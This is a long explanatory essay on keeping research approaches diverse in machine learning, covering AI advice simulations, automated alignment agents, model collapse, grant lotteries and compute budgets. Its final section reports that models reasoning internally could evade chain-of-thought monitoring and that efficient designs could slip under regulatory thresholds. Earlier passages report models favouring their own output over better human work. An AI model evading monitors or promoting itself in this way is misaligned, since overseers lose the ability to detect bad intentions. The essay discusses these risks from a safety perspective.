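Asking for advice also wasted time. The choices a team was advised to copy from the leader might work only in combination with the leader's other ten, just as Ada's laboratory could not benefit from copying a single change of Ben's. A team rejected unsuitable advice, but lost a round it could have used to try something else. At the highest rate of AI use, teams spent about 79% of their rounds asking for advice and only 11% exploring for themselves, so they made fewer discoveries for their neighbours to copy.

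Teams that could explore only five choices by themselves kept a small benefit from the AI's advice. More skilled teams, which could explore 15, also improved faster at first but often finished with worse results than similar teams without AI.

### Randomized and personalized advice

Fazelpour and colleagues then tried two ways of making the advice less uniform. A randomized system passed on the choices of a team drawn at random from the top tenth of teams. A personalized system could advise on ten choices, and it told each team which single change among them would help that team most.

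| Advice | When the two parts are separate | When the parts are closely linked |
|---|---|---|
| The same for everyone | Helps, mainly at low or moderate use | Little or no benefit, and harmful at high use |
| Randomized | Helps, even at high use | Little or no benefit, and harmful at high use |
| Personalized | Helps, but slightly less than randomized advice | Helps substantially |

Randomization prevents everyone from copying the same leader, but the advice may still not suit the team that receives it. Personalized advice takes the team's other choices into account, so it wastes fewer rounds. It also sends different teams in different directions. When teams used it sparingly, the community was as diverse as it would have been without AI, or slightly more so.

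The two systems also differed in how much they recommended, since one suggested ten choices at once and the other a single change. To find out which difference mattered, Fazelpour and colleagues tested a third system that still copied ten choices from another team but selected the team whose choices would best suit the recipient. It did much better than uniform advice, so the advantage came largely from fitting the advice to the recipient.

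Randomized advice did slightly better when the parts were completely separate, probably because fit with the other part no longer mattered. Personalized advice could also lead a team to the nearest local peak by always recommending the best immediate step. It became more useful when teams spent more of their own effort on the choices AI couldn't help with.

Giving AI to everyone isn't always best either. O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, in *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization*, describe a 2025 version of the simulation in which AI advised on only four of the 20 choices. When researchers often asked it instead of their colleagues, communities did best if only half their members had access.

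The case for personalization generously assumes that the system knows everything about a team's methods and exactly how well each change would work. Results were only slightly worse when the system sometimes made mistakes, but the simulated teams always recognised bad advice immediately. Real researchers may follow bad advice for years, particularly on subjects they know little about, so the simulation probably understates the harm AI can do. It may also understate the benefits of a shared system, because the uniform advice it models only includes ideas that some team has already tried.

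AI models don't all give identical advice, but the range of their advice can be narrow. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) cite a study in which 27 language models produced a narrower set of claims than basic web searches did. In their own experiment, they asked 29 models to describe promising solutions to climate change, using 64 versions of the question and collecting 50 answers to each. They concluded that specialised models can help preserve a broader range of perspectives. Earlier studies most often attribute the narrowing to post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, so a new architecture would not necessarily give researchers more varied advice.

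### AI systems that do research

Researchers are more tempted to rely on AI as the models improve. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers tried to make a model-training program run faster. Those who used Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that others reached in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

Models still have habits that could make research more conventional. The research group Epoch AI tests them on its own work, which includes planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best model averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models in a later round met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas and relied on their first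 attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A group that let one model both propose ideas and choose between them might therefore discard its human members' most original suggestions.

Owen (2026) gives an early answer of "no" in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, but AI systems can already do well on narrower research problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, testing each with about 30 minutes of training, and sharing their results.

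For comparison, 28 experienced researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. The conditions favored the agents, because their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing how it performed.

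The agents succeeded even though they mostly used the same methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a well-known earlier paper. On power-seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model to favour better answers over worse ones. Chen and colleagues measured the variety of methods with Shannon entropy, which is easier to interpret as an effective number of methods:

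*D* = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*)

Here *pᵢ* is the share of proposals that use method *i*. Five equally common methods give *D* = 5. If 98% of proposals use one method and 2% use another, *D* is only 1.1.

Agents that explored a broader range of methods did not do better. Starting them from human ideas didn't help either, even when each of the five agents received a different one. This is evidence against the view that automated research always needs more diversity, but it comes from a setting where a mistake wasted little time, because an agent could test a method in half an hour and get a clear score. On two of the problems, the agents changed their main method when another began to score higher.

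Sharing results also seemed to help. In a test on sycophancy, the agents achieved 23.3% of the possible improvement when they could read each other's findings and 17.1% when they couldn't. Each figure comes from a single run, but the difference fits Rosenstock and colleagues' finding that isolation offers little protection when evidence is clear.

The agents' usual methods were not always the best available. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that another model judged novel enough, the results on the main tests were as good or better. In more open-ended tests, the novel method did much better on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy. The judge rated human researchers' ideas on these two problems as slightly less novel than the agents' ordinary ones, so human researchers were not an obvious source of novelty.

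Much of the most important research has no clear score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, leaving developers confident in an unsafe system. Adding similar agents would offer little protection, because models often make the same mistakes. A researcher with different assumptions is more valuable than Chen and colleagues' results suggest when a score can't reveal an error.

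### Models that learn from one another's text

Text that models write can end up in the training data of later models. A model that learns only from its own text can't recover what that text leaves out. If each passage has a one-in-a-thousand chance of mentioning some rare fact, there is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 passages will mention it. Over many rounds of such training, a model can deteriorate badly, which researchers call model collapse.

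*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) tested whether several models resist collapse better than one. Hodel and West started with identical copies of a small language model and divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text equally between 1, 2, 4 or 16 of them. After training, the models wrote new text. Hodel and West pooled this text, shuffled it and divided it among the models for the next round of training, repeating the process for ten rounds.

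They measured performance by perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts the words of real text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *pₜ*)

Here *pₜ* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and *n* is the number of tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, and lower values are better.

A single model did best at first because it had learned from all the original text, but it led in average perplexity for only two or three rounds, depending on the model family. Over ten rounds, a group of four models had the best average. The group of 16 did poorly at first because each member had seen so little text, but it improved as the rounds went on.

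Diversity became more valuable when Hodel and West used a model nearly three times as large, and the best number of models over ten rounds rose from four to 16. Replacing 10% of the artificial text with real text in each round helped the single model most but did not change the overall pattern.

Hodel and West explain that a model learns little from text that resembles what it already produces, while text from a different model may contain something it has lost. But dividing the text among models also exposes each one to less of the poor-quality material, which could help even if the models were all alike. Further tests suggested that the amount of training text doesn't account for the whole effect.

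The experiment differs greatly from commercial practice. Its models had at most about 355 million parameters, and at least 90% of their later training text was artificial, whereas developers can keep using the human text they already have. The models also differed mainly in their training text. In one variation, Hodel and West combined two model families, OPT and GPT-2, and found that a single model could lose even its early advantage. Both families are transformers, so the experiment doesn't show whether mixing different architectures would give better protection.

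## Ways to keep alternatives under test, and what they cost

Modellers have found many ways to keep simulated communities from agreeing too soon, but some would make bad policy. In 2023 the philosophers Jingyi Wu and Cailin O'Connor reviewed these mechanisms and asked which ones real scientists could adopt with acceptable drawbacks. They favour reserving smaller sums for less promising options, giving long-term support to laboratories that pursue those options, awarding grants by weighted lottery, and requiring companies to share their results. They also support recruiting researchers from varied backgrounds and promoting work that colleagues tend to overlook.

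Wu and O'Connor reject limits on communication among scientists, such as funding fewer conferences or slowing journal publication. When the better option is easy to identify, such limits would delay learning for almost no benefit. Too little communication could also split a field into camps that never agree. Wu and O'Connor make an exception for temporary isolation used to check for errors, as when the Event Horizon Telescope's four teams worked separately.

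Some ways of keeping alternatives under test work only because people behave badly. In one of Wu's models, a dominant group ignores a marginalized group's results, while the marginalized group reads everyone's. The dominant group therefore has less evidence and takes longer to settle on one option. The marginalized group learns from this longer period of testing and reaches the truth more often. Wu and O'Connor would make the marginalized group's work better known so that everyone could learn from it, rather than preserve the injustice for this benefit. They are also wary of encouraging stubbornness, which can make disagreement permanent.

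### Why researchers leave exploration to others

In *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016) argue that scientists left to themselves take too few risks. In their model, as Rosenstock and colleagues describe it, one option always yields 0. The other yields 1 on average, but with a standard deviation of 9, so a single try does worse than the safe option about 46% of the time. In each round, researchers explore the option with the worse record with probability *ε* and otherwise choose the one with the better record. If *ε* is 0.05, they explore in about one round out of twenty.

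The community benefits from a higher *ε* than its members would choose. Suppose that ten researchers each produce one unit of useful work a year, and that testing an alternative takes one of them a year. The alternative has a 10% chance of being better, in which case everyone produces an extra half-unit a year for the next ten years. The tester loses 1 unit and expects to gain only 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.5, so nobody volunteers, although the ten together would expect to gain 5.

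With a 30% chance of success, the tester would expect to gain 1.5 units, so the test would be worth running even for one person. But a researcher who waits for a colleague to do it gets the same 1.5 units without losing a year. *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge* (2022) finds the same problem in a model of two people who may see each other's results. They explore less than would be best for the pair. Better communication usually increases their joint payoff, but that payoff drops suddenly at the point where one of them begins to leave exploration to the other.

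Secrecy lets AI companies avoid part of this problem, because a company that finds a better design can keep the benefit to itself. But secrecy also hides failures, so several companies may pay to test the same designs that don't work. MiniMax's explanation of why it gave up its hybrid design was useful to other developers for this reason.

Wu and O'Connor suggest that governments could require companies to publish research after a fixed period, or use patents to protect companies that share it. They acknowledge that a strict rule might discourage companies from doing the research at all. This risk is serious because businesses carry out about 75% of research and development in the United States. A rule that covered only failed experiments would burden companies less, but it would be hard to enforce, since each company would decide what counted as a failure.

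### Lotteries and protected laboratories

Scientists who review grant applications tend to prefer proposals that resemble earlier work. In *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, Avin simulated how this preference affects a field. Scientists propose projects on an epistemic landscape, and a funder can afford about one in five. Under peer review, the funder chooses the most valuable projects within two steps of something already tried, because reviewers can't judge the rest. Under a lottery, it chooses at random.

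On large landscapes, the lottery had produced more valuable results than peer review after 50 simulated years. Another method, "triage", awarded half the grants by peer review and the other half by a lottery among projects that reviewers couldn't judge. It stayed ahead of peer review even when reviewers could judge projects four or five steps away.

Avin ran each setting only five times in these comparisons. Avin also made all the scientists equally skilled, so the lottery never wasted money on someone incompetent. Much of a reviewer's job is to screen out such applicants, so real funders usually review applications before drawing lots. According to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), the Health Research Council of New Zealand was the first to adopt a partial lottery, in 2013, and the Swiss National Science Foundation followed in 2019.

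The largest British trial of partial randomisation began in 2022. Reviewers check applications for small grants in the humanities and social sciences, and those that pass go into a draw. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose by about 70%, and that the share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%. These figures don't measure whether the applicants or winners used varied methods.

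A weighted lottery gives better-rated proposals better odds without excluding the rest. Suppose a funder has four grants and ten sound proposals. Eight use transformers, and reviewers rank the other two last. A funder who follows the ranking supports neither. If a lottery gives each of those two a 25% chance, the funder supports one of them every second round on average, and each transformer proposal still has a 44% chance. But a lottery can't choose a method nobody proposes. Wu and O'Connor recommend lotteries mainly where experts disagree about which options are promising and the field can take its time.

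Lotteries also make it easier to measure what a grant achieves, because chance decides who wins. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, by Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, used the New Zealand scheme to compare the output of winners and losers among 88 researchers over an average of 3.8 years. A funder of unusual machine-learning methods could evaluate its grants the same way.

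A single grant may not keep an alternative under test if the laboratory has to return to mainstream work when the grant ends. Wu and O'Connor point out that long-term grants let a few laboratories stay with the alternative, so that other scientists don't have to switch to it. Viola recommends varied doctoral programmes for a similar reason, since students have to learn some method anyway. Wu and O'Connor add that people who take on less promising work are less likely to make a discovery, so funders should compensate them for the risk.

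### Who pays for alternatives in machine learning

Public funders can't direct how companies use their computers, but they can provide public ones. The OECD-published essay on narrowing research recommends more public computing power and data, along with funding that allows for failure in work on methods outside deep learning. It warns that officials often lack the expertise to choose such projects and are tempted to back whatever works now.

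Governments have done more to widen access to computing than to support other methods. The US National Science Foundation started a pilot of a national AI computing service in January 2024. A federal task force had estimated that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Many researchers will use such a service to train more transformers, because those are the models they know. Some programmes do aim at alternatives. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is spending £42 million on Scaling Compute, which seeks hardware that would make AI computing a thousand times cheaper. DARPA has a programme that combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

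Private investors have put far more money into alternatives. The table lists some of the larger amounts companies announced between late 2024 and early 2026.

| Company | Approach | Amount raised | What it shares with current models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs, founded by Yann LeCun | World models | $1.03 billion | Deep networks |
| World Labs, founded by Fei-Fei Li | Models of three-dimensional space | $1 billion | Deep networks |
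| Unconventional AI | New, energy-efficient hardware | $475 million | Still aims to run neural networks |
| Liquid AI | Small hybrids of convolution and attention | $250 million | Deep networks, some attention |
| Inception | Diffusion language models | $50 million | Transformers trained on text |

These companies weaken the claim that nobody will fund a serious alternative. But they all still rely on neural networks, so they offer little protection if neural networks are the problem. Ndea, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2025, moves somewhat further from the usual approach. It works on program synthesis, in which software searches for a short program that fits a set of examples, though it uses deep learning to guide the search.

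### Benchmarks that reward other qualities

The OECD essay also suggests benchmarks that expose the weaknesses of deep learning, such as its energy use. Researchers working on other methods could then aim for a record on these benchmarks, even if their methods were less accurate overall.

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, rewards learning from little data. Its main track limits entrants to 100 million words, roughly what a child might encounter by the age of 13, whereas large language models learn from trillions. In the first contest, the best entries outperformed some models trained on trillions of words. But those entries used a modified transformer, as did the 2024 winner, so changing what the benchmark rewarded led to better transformers before it led to a rival design. The organisers also found in 2024 that entries trained with more computing power tended to do better.

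Contest rules can also exclude alternatives by accident. AlgoPerf, another contest, rewards faster training, but it specifies which neural networks entrants must train. A contest meant to attract other model families would have to leave the choice of model open and limit data, energy or computing time instead.

### What 5% of a supercomputer buys

Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol that opened in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. If its managers reserved 5% of its time for alternatives to the transformer, researchers would have about 272 chips all year, or 2.4 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the reserved time would be worth about $4.8 million a year, out of about $95 million for the whole machine.

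Training a network with *N* active parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations. A chip of this kind can perform roughly 1.44 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour, so

chip-hours ≈ 6*ND* / (1.44 × 10¹⁸)

The table applies this formula to two designs from the earlier comparisons and to a larger model. The last row assumes a leading company's 90-day run on 100,000 chips.

| Training run | Chip-hours | Runs a year from 5% of Isambard-AI | Runs a year from 5% of a company's 100,000 chips |
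|---|---|---|---|
| Size of Kimi Linear (3 billion active parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) | 17,500 | 136 | 2,500 |
| Size of Nvidia's hybrid (8 billion, 3.5 trillion) | 117,000 | 20 | 375 |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 4.4 million | 0.5 | 10 |
| 100,000 chips for 90 days | 216 million | 0.01 | 0.2 |

A fair test takes more than one run, because researchers have to tune the new design and train a transformer for comparison. If each test takes ten runs, the reserved share of Isambard-AI would cover tests of six designs at the smallest size and one at the next size up. That is enough to eliminate poor designs and identify a promising one.

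The reserved time is not enough to find the kind of weakness that MiniMax noticed only in larger models. Training one pair of 70-billion-parameter models, one of each design, would take more than three and a half years of reserved time. A company that set aside 5% of 100,000 chips could train the same pair with a fifth of one year's allowance, but even it would need about five years' allowance for one run at the largest scale.

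The estimate leaves out salaries and assumes that the alternative runs well on these chips. A method that used them a tenth as efficiently would get a tenth as many runs. Such a method may need funding for suitable hardware or software before anyone can test its accuracy.

### Waste, delay and tests that are too small

Most alternatives will probably fail, but giving them 5% of a developer's training computation would set the favoured method back only slightly. By the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, a model trained with 5% less computation has about 0.8% more avoidable error. A developer whose computing power quadruples every year would make up the difference in about two weeks. A two-week delay can matter to a company racing its competitors, which is a reason to expect companies to explore less than public funders do.

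Keeping alternatives under test is harder to justify when a test can hurt someone. Doctors shouldn't give patients a treatment they believe is worse just to keep studying it, and Wu and O'Connor accept that this limits exploration. Researchers can compare most machine-learning designs on stored data, so the problem arises mainly when someone deploys an unproven system.

Deciding when to stop supporting a method is harder. A method may deserve support even when everyone correctly judges it worse than its rivals, as neural networks did in 2000. But supporters of any failing method can make the same argument, and companies that manufacture doubt can exploit it. A funder can limit the waste by agreeing in advance what a method must show to get more money, such as steady improvement with more data, without requiring it to beat the transformer at the start.

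Small tests create the opposite risk, that a funder will abandon a good method too soon. If an alternative needs a minimum amount of work before it shows results, twenty tiny grants may all produce discouraging results. Wu and O'Connor suggest that funders coordinate, which would help here. Several public programmes could use small tests to choose a candidate, then pool their reserved shares for one large test.

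### Whether new methods would outrun oversight

A successful search for alternatives could also make AI more dangerous. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A design that needed only a hundredth of the usual computation could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations while using 10²⁴, a tenth of the threshold. Regulators can still designate such a model as a systemic risk, but only if they notice it.

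New designs may also be harder to monitor. In 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues, some from several leading AI companies, warned that if models reason through internal activity instead of written text, developers could lose one of their best ways to spot bad intentions.

Supporters of exploration can reply that companies will look for better designs anyway, and that public projects let safety researchers study those designs while they are small. This is only a partial answer, since public money could also speed up their discovery. A stronger reply is that some alternatives are meant to be safer. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025 with about $30 million, is trying to build an AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own.

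Funders could require each design to pass oversight tests before they pay for a larger version. This condition would apply only to the projects they fund. Once a team had published an efficient new method, any company could scale it up without the tests, so the openness that Wu and O'Connor recommend would carry a risk. Funders could reduce that risk by giving safety researchers the results some months before publication, but other scientists would then have to wait for the evidence.
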